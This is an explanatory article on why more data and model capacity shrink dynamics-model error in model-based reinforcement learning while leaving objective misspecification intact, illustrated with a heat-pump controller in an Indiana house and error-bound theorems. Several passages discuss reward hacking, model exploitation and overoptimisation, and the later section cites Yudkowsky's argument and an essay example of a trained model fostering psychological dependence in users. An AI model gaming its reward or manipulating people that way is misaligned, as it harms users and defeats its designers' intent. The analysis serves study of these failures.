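# Why more data and capacity shrink dynamics-model error but can amplify objective misspecification

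## Two ways a controller that plans with a learned model can fail

A controller that plans with a learned model learns from past data how its surroundings respond to its actions. It then predicts the results of possible actions and takes those whose predicted results score best on some measure of success. It can fail because its predictions are wrong (dynamics-model error). It can also predict well and still fail because the measure of success is not what its designers or users wanted (objective misspecification).

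According to the asymmetry argument, progress in machine learning affects these faults differently. More data and larger models improve the predictions but do not correct the measure of success, and better predictions let the controller pursue a wrong measure more effectively. The argument is made mostly in AI safety, where people worry that more capable systems will pursue badly chosen goals more competently, but it also applies to a home heating system that plans with a learned model.

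### The control loop in a heated house

In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) ran a controller of this kind for a month in an occupied 1920s house in Indiana with an electric heat pump and backup resistance heaters. They used model-based reinforcement learning, in which a system learns a model of its surroundings and uses it to choose actions that earn a numerical reward.

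The *state* describes the situation in which the controller makes a decision. Here it consists of the indoor temperature, which the controller can influence, and the outdoor temperature and sunshine, which it cannot. The *action* is what the controller can change directly, here the electric power of the heat pump and the backup heaters. A *policy* is the rule for choosing an action in each state.

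The loop starts with data. A transition is a record of a state, the action taken in it and the state that followed, and the researchers began with hourly records from one November, when the ordinary thermostat was running the house. To these they fitted a *dynamics model*, a function that predicts the next state from the current state and action. Theirs treats the house as a small electrical circuit:

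C × (rate of change of T) = (Tₘ − T)/Rₘ + (Tₒ − T)/Rₒ + Q

T is the indoor temperature, Tₘ the temperature of the building's heavy parts, Tₒ the outdoor temperature, and Q the heat from the equipment and the sun. C is the heat needed to warm the house by one degree, and the resistances Rₘ and Rₒ measure how slowly heat passes between the air and the walls and between the air and the outdoors. Fitting the model means choosing C, Rₘ and Rₒ so that the predicted temperatures come close to the recorded ones. On data held back from the fitting, the error was 0.64 °C.

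The controller then searched every hour for the heating plan with the best predicted score over the next 24 hours, carried out its first hour and measured the result. *Multi-zone HVAC Control with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that replanning like this compensates well for errors in the model. Each midnight the controller adjusted the circuit's parameters to fit the day's new transitions.

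The score comes from a reward function, which assigns a number to each step. The *return* of a policy is the discounted sum of the rewards it collects,

J = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In the Indiana house the reward charged 15 cents for each kilowatt-hour, 80 cents for each kilowatt of peak demand, and three dollars for each hour spent one degree away from a schedule of 18 °C between midnight and six and 20 °C otherwise. (The planner itself minimised a simpler cost, whose weights the controller tuned each night so that its plans would earn more of this reward.)

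The model and the reward therefore come from different sources. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022) observe in *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that people often define the reward explicitly, leaving the dynamics as the main thing to learn. The three-dollar figure in Indiana, for example, came from hand-tuning in preliminary simulations.

### Three kinds of error

The *true reward* is the reward function that expresses what the designer wants, and the *proxy reward* is the one the controller optimises. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026), proxies arise when engineers write down an approximation of a complex goal by hand, or when a system infers a reward from human feedback. In building control, engineers mostly write the proxy by hand. For example, the controller in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control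 in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) receives a comfort penalty only for degrees outside 20 to 26 °C, because the test building lacked the sensors for richer comfort indices that include humidity and air speed.

*Estimation error* comes from having finite data, and falls as data grow. The thermostat settings in the November records from Indiana were mostly constant, so the house seldom warmed or cooled enough to reveal its thermal properties. When the researchers used another method to fit the same circuit to data from a different winter, with nightly temperature drops, they got a resistance to the outdoors of 2.04 °C per kilowatt instead of 1.07. The two fits also treated solar heat differently, but some of the gap is presumably estimation error. *Neural Parameter Estimation of RC Thermal Building Models for Model Predictive Control* (2026) tests how much such models depend on the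 length of the training record by varying it from 12 to 72 days, since a newly installed sensor has little recorded data.

*Approximation error* is the error that would remain even with unlimited data, because no setting of the model's parameters matches the real system. The Indiana circuit has a single air temperature for the whole house, so it cannot represent a sunny front room and a cold back one. *Comparing Building Thermal Dynamics Models and Estimation Methods for Grid-Edge Applications* (2025) found that every model and fitting method did poorly in one of its three types of simulation, and interprets this as a limit on how well such simple models can describe a building under arbitrary control policies. Approximation error can be reduced by increasing the model's *capacity*, the range of functions it can represent, which is usually measured by the number of parameters. A model with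 more capacity generally needs more data to fit, which is one reason Mulayim and colleagues kept theirs small.

*Objective misspecification* is a systematic difference between the proxy and the true reward. Random noise in the reward is a milder problem because it tends to average out. The occupants of the Indiana house could fill in a survey whenever they felt uncomfortable, and they did so three times. On two of those occasions, the controller had met its target, with both the setpoint and the measured temperature at 18 °C, in line with the preference the occupants had stated for that hour. Two survey replies are weak evidence, but they suggest that the difference between the measured and scheduled temperatures leaves out part of what people mean by comfort.

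*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes three kinds of misspecification, taken from a taxonomy by Pan and colleagues. In a misweighting error, the proxy includes the right considerations but in the wrong proportions. In an ontological error, it uses a poor substitute for one of them, and in a scope error, it covers only part of the relevant space or time. The 18 °C complaints seem to reflect an ontological error. On a cold day in the same house, the controller let the temperature stay one to two degrees below the schedule to save energy. This is perhaps better described as misweighting, since Mulayim and colleagues trace it to the weight on discomfort.

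Another term, "objective mismatch", is easy to confuse with these. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) uses it for the fact that a dynamics model trained to predict accurately is not always the best one for control. This concerns how the model is trained, and it can occur even when the reward is correct. The Indiana team encountered it when some versions of their circuit predicted temperatures more accurately than the one they chose, but seemed to badly underestimate the effect of the heating.

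*Model exploitation* is a planner's choice of actions that look good only because the dynamics model is wrong about them. It can happen even when the model is mostly accurate, because a learning agent may seek out the small fraction of states where the model makes mistakes, as *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) points out. Exploitation of the model and exploitation of the reward look alike from outside, since in both cases a plan that scored well gives a disappointing result. Comparing predicted with measured states helps to separate them. If the house was colder than predicted, the model was at fault. If the temperature was exactly as predicted and the occupants were still cold, the reward is the likely cause.

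### The asymmetry argument as three claims

**Claim A is that dynamics error falls with data and capacity.** Each recorded transition includes the state that actually followed, which gives the model a correct answer to learn from. When there are few enough states and actions to list in a table, transition probabilities can be estimated by counting how often each state followed each state and action. Luo and colleagues note that these estimates converge to the true values as the number of samples approaches infinity. In larger worlds, the claim also depends on where the data come from. Ding, An and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe and Data-efficient Model-based Reinforcement Learning System for HVAC Control*, trained neural networks on between 10 and 1,200 days of records from a simulated office building. Even with years of data, 2.1% of predictions were off by more than 2 °C. The errors were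 largest at temperatures that the building's default controller had rarely allowed, and more records from the same controller add little information about those temperatures.

**Claim B: the same data do not correct a wrong objective.** A transition does not record the true reward. In Indiana, the nightly update fitted the circuit to the measured temperatures but left the discomfort price at three dollars. The update also changed the planner's internal weights, but towards plans with a higher predicted proxy reward, and the algorithm did not take the survey replies as input.

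Claim B depends heavily on the words "the same data", because other data, such as ratings, complaints or corrections, can provide information about the objective. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) treats dynamics samples and reward samples separately, each with its own cost and rate of improvement. Claim B therefore leaves open whether a controller could learn the right objective from a suitable source.

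In a simulated house in Brussels, a planning controller with an accurate model still failed when its objective gave discomfort too little weight. Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, gave the controller exact weather forecasts and a thermal model with a validation error of 0.25 °C, then varied only the weight on discomfort relative to energy. At the lowest weights, the plan that scored best was to leave the heating off. Over two weeks this produced 2,390 degree-hours outside the comfort band, an average of about seven degrees. With the same thermal model and the highest weight in the main series, the total was 6.5 degree-hours. Builders of such systems usually choose the weight by trial and error. A review cited by Liebeskind and colleagues covered 79 studies and found 68 reward structures with weights chosen this way.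 *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) also describes the ratio of the weights as setting the balance between energy and comfort.

**Claim C** is that stronger optimisation of a wrong objective widens the gap between proxy and true performance, and may lower true performance. *Optimisation pressure* is how hard a policy is pushed towards high proxy reward, whether by longer search, more training steps, a larger model or greater divergence from a starting policy. Claim C does not follow from Claims A and B, which imply that the flaw in the objective remains while predictions improve. Claim C adds that the flaw does more damage as the controller gets better at maximising proxy reward.

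Whether it does depends on the flaw. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) reports a definition by Skalse and colleagues, who call a proxy "unhackable" if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. With such a proxy, the last part of claim C is false. The Brussels house is weak evidence in the same direction. At some low weights, the planner left the heating off while the reinforcement learners had begun to heat, and Liebeskind and colleagues note that the planner's 24-hour horizon limits how far ahead it can trade energy against comfort. A planner that looked further ahead, and so optimised the same poor objective better, might have kept the house warmer.

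### Three outcomes that need different evidence

Suppose an ideal controller would earn 100 points of true return over a winter. The real controller loses 16 points to a poor thermal model and 4 to a badly chosen comfort weight, so it earns 80, and the objective accounts for a fifth of the shortfall. After another year of data, the controller loses only 1 point to the model and earns 95, so the objective now accounts for four fifths of the shortfall. *The objective's share of the error has grown*, although the objective does no more harm than before and the occupants are better off. Claims A and B are enough to produce this outcome.

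The *proxy gap* is the proxy return minus the true return of the same policy, on a common scale. One failure is that *the proxy gap grows*. If an upgrade raises the proxy return from 80 to 95 and the true return from 80 to 88, the gap grows from 0 to 7. The controller's score then overstates its performance, but the occupants still gain. The other failure is that *true return falls*. If it drops from 80 to 74 instead, the household would have done better without the upgrade. The range in which further gains in proxy reward come with losses in true reward is called *overoptimisation*. A fall in true return while the proxy return rises always widens the gap, but the gap can also widen when true return does not fall.

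To find how much of the loss comes from the objective, an experimenter has to separate the two losses, for instance by giving the controller a perfect dynamics model and measuring the remaining shortfall. The two losses may not add up as neatly as in the example. Measuring the proxy gap requires a common scale for proxy and true return, because doubling every weight in the reward doubles the proxy return without changing the controller's actions. Showing that true return falls doesn't require that scale, but it does require measuring true performance at several levels of optimisation with the objective held fixed. The experimenter must also rule out model exploitation, which can lower true return even when the reward is correct.

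Proofs, experiments and field measurements each supply part of the evidence. A proof can show which outcomes are possible under stated assumptions, and error bounds can put an upper limit on the return lost to a model error of a given size, but neither measures how often the objectives people write have the harmful form. In a controlled experiment, the researchers know the true reward because they wrote it. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) builds a gap between proxy and true reward into a simulated cleaning task so that a remedy's effect on the gap can be measured exactly. However, the experimenters chose the flaw, and it may be easier to exploit than the flaws designers leave by accident.

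Deployed systems have accidental flaws in their objectives but no direct measure of the true reward. The Indiana house had the voluntary survey and an index that estimates the percentage of people dissatisfied with the temperature. The index averaged 14% under the learning controller and 9.9% under a more conventional planner, which had run two winters earlier with a different discomfort price. The two runs differed in so many ways that comparing them reveals little about the effect of optimisation pressure. Testing claim C there would require another winter month with a better planner and the same three-dollar discomfort price.

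## Theory: how data and capacity reduce dynamics-model error

Claim A is about predictions, but the owner of a controller cares about return. The *simulation lemma* connects the two by bounding the difference between the return a policy earns in a learned model and the return it earns in the real world. In *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, Lobel and Parr (2024) credit the original lemma to a 2002 paper by Kearns and Singh and prove both the usual bound and a sharper one.

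### From a one-step error to a wrong return

When the same policy runs from the same starting state in the world and in the model, the model can differ from the world in two ways.

The transition error, ε_T, is the largest L1 distance in any state between the model's next-state probabilities and the world's. The L1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. A distance of 0.02 means that the model puts 1% of the probability on the wrong next states, because the sum counts misplaced probability twice, once where it is missing and once where it is surplus. The reward error, ε_R, is the largest difference between the reward in the world and in the model. Rewards lie between 0 and 1.

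After one step, the two distributions over states differ by at most ε_T. The second step starts from distributions that already differ, and the model adds a new error of up to ε_T. The old difference cannot grow in the meantime, because a transition only redistributes probability. After t steps the distributions therefore differ by at most tε_T. Since no state pays more than 1 or less than 0, the expected reward at step t is wrong by at most half of that, tε_T/2, plus the reward error ε_R. It remains to discount these errors and add them up over all steps. The sum of γᵗ is 1/(1−γ) and the sum of tγᵗ is γ/(1−γ)², which gives

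|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R/(1−γ) + γε_T/(2(1−γ)²),

where V is the policy's return in the world and V̂ its return in the model.

With a discount of 0.9, the highest possible return is 10. A transition error of 0.02 can then make the predicted return wrong by at most 0.9, and a reward error of 0.02 by at most 0.2. With a discount of 0.99, the maximum effect of the transition error is almost fifty times that of the reward error. Luo and colleagues also note that reward error is the less severe of the two. A reward error affects only the step at which it occurs, while a transition error leaves the system in the wrong state for the steps that follow. The comparison depends on the units, since 0.02 of probability has no natural equivalent in reward. Still, the reward error is not the worse of two numerically equal errors, so the asymmetry argument has to rest on how each error changes with more data.

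The usual bound is loose when the horizon is long. It adds a fresh ε_T at every step, and after enough steps it has misplaced more than all the probability there is. Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap between the two distributions, which keeps at least a fraction 1 − ε_T/2 of its size at each step. Their bound is

|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1−γ) − (1−ε_R)/(1−γ(1−ε_T/2)).

In the example with a discount factor of 0.9 and no reward error, the new bound is 0.826 instead of 0.9. With a discount factor of 0.99, the usual bound is 99 out of a possible 100, and the new one is about 50. No better bound exists under the same assumptions, because Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches it. In their case, one state gives a reward of 1 at every step forever and another gives no reward, but the model wrongly predicts that the system moves from the first to the second with probability ε_T/2 per step. This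 error has the same effect as lowering the discount factor.

So far the policy has been fixed, but a planner picks the policy with the highest predicted return. If the model's prediction is off by at most ε for every policy, the best policy's predicted return is at most ε too low, and the chosen policy's is at most ε too high. Since the chosen policy's predicted return is at least as high as the best policy's, its true return is lower by at most 2ε, or 1.65 out of 10 in the example. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) derives the same factor of two for a system that simulates a list of candidate actions and scores only the final state of each. If the best candidate leads the second best by more than 2ε, the system picks it.

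The argument also applies to a planner with a wrong objective, as long as ε_R includes the difference between the proxy and the true reward. With both errors at 0.02, the usual bound limits the loss of true return to 2 × (0.9 + 0.2) = 2.2. As the dynamics model becomes perfect, the limit falls to 0.4. The bound is therefore useful when the proxy is nearly right everywhere. If the proxy is off by 0.5 in some states, the limit is 10 even with a perfect dynamics model. That is the whole return, so the bound rules out no amount of loss. The actual loss may also rise while the limit falls, so the lemma does not settle claim C.

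### What data remove and what capacity removes

In the tabular case, where a model can list every state and action, the rate at which transition error falls is well known. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* considers a learner that observes m transitions from a given state and action and estimates the probabilities by counting. With probability at least 1−δ, the L1 error is at most

c × √(|S| log(1/δ)/m),

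where |S| is the number of states and c a constant. Halving the error takes four times as many transitions, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many. More states mean more probabilities to estimate, and so a larger error for the same m.

A planner can find a near-optimal policy before its model is accurate. If A is the set of actions, a number of samples proportional to |S|²|A|/((1−γ)⁴ε²), ignoring logarithms, is enough to estimate the return of every policy to within ε. The textbook shows that a number proportional to |S||A|/((1−γ)³ε²) is enough to find a policy within ε of the best. With a thousand states and a discount of 0.9, the second number is thousands of times smaller, constants aside. Fewer samples are enough because the planner needs only the average value of the next state, which is one number for each state and action, rather than every transition probability.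 No method can improve on the second number by more than a constant factor.

A table can represent any transition probabilities, so it has no approximation error. Most real models do, and Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, analyse what happens when the real system is not in the class of models the learner considers. They compare the learned policy with any reference policy. When costs vary between 0 and 1, the learned policy's extra cost is at most

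planning error + ½(c₁ + c₂) × γ/(1−γ)² × (modelling error + generalisation error).

The factors c₁ and c₂ describe how well the data cover the two policies. The modelling error is the L1 error of the best model in the class, averaged over the data, and corresponds to approximation error. The generalisation error is the extra error from fitting the model to m transitions, and corresponds to estimation error. It typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, and almost as fast as 1/m in ideal conditions.

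Greater capacity reduces the modelling error but typically increases the generalisation error, so a larger model can be worse until there are enough data to fit it. Suppose that, with m transitions, a small model has a modelling error of 0.02 and a generalisation error of 0.4/√m, while a large model has errors of 0.002 and 2/√m. With 1,600 transitions, the total error is 0.03 for the small model and 0.052 for the large one. With 160,000 transitions, it is 0.021 for the small model and 0.007 for the large one. Claim A therefore holds best when data and capacity grow together. The total error levels off at the modelling error if only the data grow, and it may increase if only capacity grows.

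### Whether the data cover the new policy

In Ross and Bagnell's bound, c₁ and c₂ are each the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often a policy visits the pair to how often the pair appears in the data. If both policies visit every pair exactly as often as it appears in the data, both factors are 1, and an error of 0.02 gives a bound of 1.8, twice the 0.9 from the simulation lemma.

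Suppose a new heating policy spends 10% of its time at a combination of temperature and heating power that makes up 0.1% of the records. Its factor is at least 100, and the bound rises to about 91, even though a policy can lose at most 10 in this problem. The model may still be accurate at that combination, but its average error on the records is little evidence of that. If the new policy goes where there are no data, the factor is infinite, and the learned policy can be arbitrarily worse than the one that collected the data. Ross and Bagnell expect results close to the worst case in practice. Where data are scarce, the model may badly underestimate the cost, which can lead to model exploitation.

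More data from the old policy does not change these ratios, as the office building simulated by Ding and colleagues illustrated, but data from the new policy does. Ross and Bagnell propose that the learner collect half of each new batch by running its current policy and half by following a fixed exploration scheme, then refit the model to all the data collected so far and plan again. The resulting guarantee no longer depends on how well the original data covered the learned policy. It still requires that the exploration scheme visit the states a good policy would visit, and that some model in the class fit the collected data well. The nightly refitting in the Indiana house resembled the current-policy half of this procedure, since each day's transitions came from the controller then in use.

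Luo and colleagues present a second version of the simulation lemma that replaces the coverage ratio with the distance between policies. Its bound adds the model's error on the data to a term based on the KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) between the new policy and the one that collected the data. Better modelling reduces the first term but not the second. The second term also makes the bound very loose. With a discount of 0.9 and a divergence of only 0.01, it is 28, nearly three times the highest possible return.

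### Whether training reduces the right error

All these bounds need a small L1 error, which the usual way of training a dynamics model may not produce. The Indiana circuit predicts a single temperature. If it predicts 19.9 °C and the house reaches 20.0 °C, the predicted and actual distributions don't overlap, so their L1 distance is 2, the largest possible value. Applied literally, the simulation lemma gives the same bound for this excellent prediction as for one that is wrong by many degrees.

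Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, argues that this mismatch may explain why learned models have a worse reputation in practice than in theory. In the theory, the model assigns a probability to each possible next state, and the learner chooses the model that makes the recorded transitions most likely. If the model class contains the true dynamics and there are enough data, the KL divergence between model and world becomes small, and by a standard inequality so does the L1 error. If the data also cover the policy, the model predicts the policy's return accurately. But in deep reinforcement learning, researchers more often train a model to output a single next state and minimise its squared distance from the recorded one. Without further assumptions, a small squared distance does not imply a small L1 error. Jiang cites work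 by Talvitie in which models of video frames readily generated screens that the real system could never produce, which a model with a small L1 error would rarely do.

Squared distance is a sound training target when value changes smoothly with the state, so that states close together have similar future returns. An error of a tenth of a degree then changes the predicted return only a little. Such smoothness is plausible for a house but less so for an image, where a difference of a few pixels can determine whether a game continues.

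Another approach scores a model on how well it predicts the rewards of the next several steps and ignores the states it predicts. Researchers informally call this the "MuZero loss", after a game-playing program whose model learned to predict values as well as rewards. Jiang shows that this loss can favour a wrong model even with unlimited data. In his example, the world moves at random to state A, where going left gives a reward of 1 and going right gives 0, or to state C, where the rewards are reversed. A wrong model always moves to a state B, where both actions give one half. When the recorded actions are random, the wrong model has an expected squared error of 1/4 and the true model 1/2, because the true model samples A or C at random and its sample often differs from the state that occurred. Yet the wrong model predicts a return of one half for a policy whose actual return is 1. More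 data would only make the learner more certain to choose the wrong model.

Claim A thus holds only if the training loss measures an error that matters for return. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from Lobel and Parr's result. The paper suggests that improvements must come from changing what the model learns to minimise, since sharper analysis of the simulation lemma has little left to offer.

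### Errors that compound

For models that predict a point rather than a probability, distance is a more sensible measure of error. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) uses the Wasserstein metric, which is the average distance one has to move probability to turn one distribution into another. By this measure, a prediction of 19.9 °C is 0.1 °C from an outcome of 20.0 °C. Unlike misplaced probability, this distance can grow from step to step, which is called *compounding error*, because the model starts each new prediction from its own slightly wrong previous one.

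How fast it grows depends on the *Lipschitz constant* K, the largest factor by which one step can stretch the distance between two states. If each step adds an error of at most Δ, the error after n steps is at most

Δ × (1 + K + K² + … + Kⁿ⁻¹).

If Δ is 0.1 °C and each step lasts an hour, the error never exceeds 1 °C when K is 0.9. After a day, it can reach 2.4 °C when K is 1 and 39 °C when K is 1.2. Houses are a favourable case because, under the same heating plan, two copies of a house that start a degree apart tend to converge, as the warmer one loses heat faster. Errors are more likely to grow in a balancing robot or a helicopter. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), many practical methods simulate only a few steps ahead, or train several models and treat disagreement between them as a warning, because errors compound. More data still help in an unstable system, because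 they reduce Δ and the whole bound is proportional to it, but a given reduction in Δ adds only a few more steps of reliable prediction.

### Separate budgets for dynamics and reward

Asadi and colleagues assume that the learner knows the reward. Timor and colleagues extend their analysis to a learned reward model, which gives each kind of error its own coefficient. Their Lemma 1 applies to worlds without randomness. It uses three Lipschitz constants: L_f for the dynamics, L_r for the reward and L_π for the policy, which measures how sharply the action changes with the state. Let ε_dyn be the largest one-step error of the dynamics model and ε_rew the largest error of the reward model. If γL_f(1+L_π) is less than 1, the predicted return differs from the real one by at most

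ε_rew/(1−γ) + ε_dyn × γL_r(1+L_π)/((1−γ)(1−γL_f(1+L_π))).

The proof compares the two runs of the policy step by step. When their states differ, the policy's actions can differ too, so each step can multiply the state gap by up to L_f(1+L_π) and add up to ε_dyn. At each step, the reward model is wrong by at most ε_rew, and the state gap changes the true reward by at most L_r(1+L_π) times the gap. Discounting and summing these reward errors gives the bound, because the condition on γL_f(1+L_π) ensures that discounting shrinks the gap's effect faster than the dynamics can increase it.

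With a discount of 0.9, L_f and L_π both 0.5, and L_r equal to 1, the coefficient on dynamics error is about 42 and the coefficient on reward error is 10. If the reward changes only a tenth as fast with the state, so that L_r is 0.1, the dynamics coefficient drops to about 4, which is smaller than the reward coefficient. Raising L_f to 0.7 with L_r back at 1 increases the dynamics coefficient to about 245. At an L_f of 0.75 the condition fails and there is no bound, even though the dynamics alone would still shrink any gap. Timor and colleagues leave the behaviour beyond this point as an open question.

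The bound held in all 525 small simulated problems used to test it. It was almost exact in a few, but usually far too high. The median ratio of the bound to the actual error was 29 in one family of problems and 286 in the other. The bound is therefore more useful for understanding what makes errors harmful than for predicting how large they will be.

The lemma also suggests how to divide a budget between transitions and reward labels. Theorem 1 assumes that both errors fall as power laws, ε_dyn in proportion to N_dyn^(−α) and ε_rew in proportion to N_rew^(−β), where N_dyn and N_rew are the numbers of samples. A transition costs c_dyn and a reward label c_rew. At the best split, the last dollar spent on either kind of sample lowers the bound by the same amount, which leads to

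N_dyn/N_rew = (α/β) × γL_r(1+L_π)/(1−γL_f(1+L_π)) × (c_rew/c_dyn) × (ε_dyn/ε_rew).

With the first set of constants above, equal exponents and labels that cost ten times as much as transitions, the formula gives about 42 transitions per label if the two errors are equal at the optimum. The best split satisfies this formula, but the formula alone cannot be used to compute it because the error ratio depends on the split. In 30 test problems, the ratio calculated with the Lipschitz constants was also too high by a median factor of nearly 2,000. When Timor and colleagues replaced these constants with the measured sensitivity of the return to each error, the typical discrepancy in a set of nonlinear problems was about 5%, but measuring that sensitivity may be impractical for large systems.

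In Theorem 1, claim A holds without limit because the dynamics error follows a power law that falls to zero, with no remaining approximation error. The theorem also assumes that each reward sample gives the true reward, so collecting more samples eventually removes the reward error too. This assumption is reasonable when the labels are correct or contain only random noise, but averaging more labels does not remove a systematic bias.

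## Theory: why data about the world do not correct a wrong objective

The best-known informal version of claim B is item 21 of Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2022). The document lists his reasons for expecting advanced AI to kill everyone. He is writing about systems far more powerful than a heating controller, but the central step of his argument applies to both.

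### The "reality hits back" argument

A system with a wrong belief about the world makes wrong predictions. Training compares those predictions with what happened and adjusts the system, which corrects the belief. Because questions about the world have roughly one answer, this process pushes very different learners towards the same beliefs. Yudkowsky thinks no comparable process exists for a utility function, the ranking of outcomes that guides what an agent tries to bring about. Many rankings are internally consistent, and an agent with any of them can still predict perfectly well. Reality "hits back" at a wrong prediction, in his phrase, but not at a goal that gives good results in the tested cases and bad ones elsewhere.

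He concludes that capabilities generalise further than alignment. In situations unlike those in training, he expects a system's skills to keep working after its good behaviour has broken down. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Nate Soares, also of MIRI, calls this one of the most central technical challenges of alignment.

A more recent essay, *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, illustrates the argument with two flaws that a model might pick up in training. Suppose it has learned the false rule that answers to logarithm problems nearly always start with the digit 2. When it uses the rule in an engineering task, the code that depends on the answer malfunctions, and a capable model can trace the fault and stop relying on the rule. Now suppose it has learned from human ratings to be nice, but also to make people psychologically dependent on it. It may notice this tendency, but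 the tendency doesn't make any calculation come out wrong. Whether the model tries to remove it depends on the model's other goals, which came from the same flawed training.

Yudkowsky writes about goals that form inside a trained system, which differ from a reward function that a designer writes. The Indiana controller scored its plans with a formula, so that formula was its objective. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning often uses no such formula when it acts. Training adjusts the network until its behaviour earns a high reward, but the goal that best describes this behaviour may differ from the reward, even if the reward was right. His main evidence is human evolution, in which natural selection favoured reproduction but produced people who use contraception. This is a single case, and natural selection works differently from neural network training. Yudkowsky anticipates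 this last objection and gives it little weight.

### What transitions reveal about the reward

For a written reward, a short calculation can take the place of the analogy. Let R be the true reward, θ the parameters of the real dynamics, and D a record of transitions. The probability of the record is

P(D | θ, R) = product over all steps of π(a | s) × P(s′ | s, a, θ),

where s′ is the next state and π the policy that chose the actions. If the controller chose them by a known proxy, R does not appear on the right-hand side. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, then gives

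P(R | D) = sum over θ of P(R | θ) × P(θ | D).

The record of transitions changes beliefs about θ, but it affects beliefs about R only if θ and R are dependent under the prior. If they are independent, P(R | θ) = P(R), and beliefs about the reward stay the same no matter how many transitions are observed.

A prior assumption can connect data about the world to the objective. Someone who thinks that people with well-insulated houses tend to like warmth would revise their guess about the household's preferences on learning that the house loses heat slowly. The accuracy of that revision depends on the assumption, which the transition data do not test.

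The calculation also changes if the record includes the behaviour of people acting on the true reward, because their choices depend on R. Someone chose the thermostat settings in the November records from Indiana, so those settings presumably carry some information about what the household liked. The fitting procedure ignored that information because it only estimated how the temperature responded to a given amount of heat. A richer model might include the windows and learn that the occupants open them above 23 °C. But a planner with a fixed proxy would use this only to predict how the house loses heat, and perhaps plan around it to save energy. The objective can improve only if the data carry information about the true reward and the algorithm uses that information to change what it optimises.

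Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, make practical use of the independence of dynamics and reward by having an agent explore without an external reward function. For each state, the agent learns policies that reach that state as often as they can. It then runs policies picked at random from this set and counts the transitions to estimate the dynamics. After exploration ends, someone supplies a reward function, and the agent plans for it without further contact with the world. With enough exploration, the resulting policy is within ε of the best for every possible reward function, even one that an adversary picks after seeing the data. This guarantee requires the larger amount of data already seen in the tabular case, which grows with the square of the number of states instead of in proportion to it.

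Rewards in this setting lie between 0 and 1, so we can replace the true reward r with its reverse, 1 − r, which is highest for what the designer wants least. The guarantee also covers this reward. A policy within ε of the best for 1 − r is within ε of the worst for r, because the two returns add up to the same total over a fixed number of steps. More exploration lowers ε, which moves the agent closer to the best policy if it receives the right reward and closer to the worst if it receives the reversed one. A designer is unlikely to write a fully reversed reward, but the example shows that the data are no more useful for optimising the right reward than the wrong one. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) explicitly aims for this neutrality, with an algorithm that reduces the error in predicted value for any policy under any reward function.

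### Why noise averages out and bias does not

A small example shows what remains after the dynamics error has gone. A thermostat hangs in a draughty corner, so the room settles at the thermostat's setting plus an unknown offset. A controller estimates the offset by averaging N observations, each with a measurement noise of standard deviation 2 °C. The average then has a variance of 4/N. The occupants want 20 °C, but the controller aims for 21 °C. The expected squared distance between the room's temperature and 20 °C is

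1 + 4/N.

| Observations | Loss from estimation | Loss from the wrong target | Total loss | Target's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 16 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.25 | 80% |
| 100 | 0.04 | 1 | 1.04 | 96% |
| 10,000 | 0.0004 | 1 | 1.0004 | 99.96% |

Increasing the number of observations from 4 to 100 nearly halves the total loss, but the total never falls below 1 because the wrong target always contributes 1. The wrong target's share of the loss therefore rises from 50% to 96%.

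The two losses simply add because the estimation error is zero on average. A systematic error in the dynamics model can instead cancel an error in the objective. Suppose the offset is −1 °C, and the occupants have learned to set the thermostat to 21 °C to get 20 °C. A simple controller that takes 21 °C as its target and assumes no offset will give them what they want. A better one learns the offset, corrects for it and heats the room to 21 °C. The improved dynamics model makes the room less comfortable, even though optimisation pressure has not increased. Upgrading one part of a system can make the outcome worse in this way whenever someone has tuned another part to compensate for the first part's faults.

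In this example, the controller received no data on the target at all. Timor and colleagues consider a learner that receives a reward at every step, but a biased one. The learner uses REINFORCE, a classic method that runs the current policy K times and makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. The average over the runs estimates the gradient g, the direction in which a small change to the policy raises its return fastest. The observed reward is the true reward plus a bias b, which may depend on the state and action. Let B be the expected discounted sum of this bias over a run, and ∇B its gradient. Proposition 2 gives the expected squared error of the estimated gradient as

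V/K + ‖∇B‖²,

where V is the variance of an estimate from a single run. If V is 100 and ∇B has length 1, going from 100 runs to 10,000 lowers the error from 2 to 1.01. Further runs can remove only the remaining 0.01. Random noise with an average of zero behaves differently. In their Theorem 2, it leaves the estimate right on average and adds at most a variance term, which shrinks in proportion to 1/K. The runs in Proposition 2 take place in the real world instead of a learned model, so the error that remains comes entirely from the reward.

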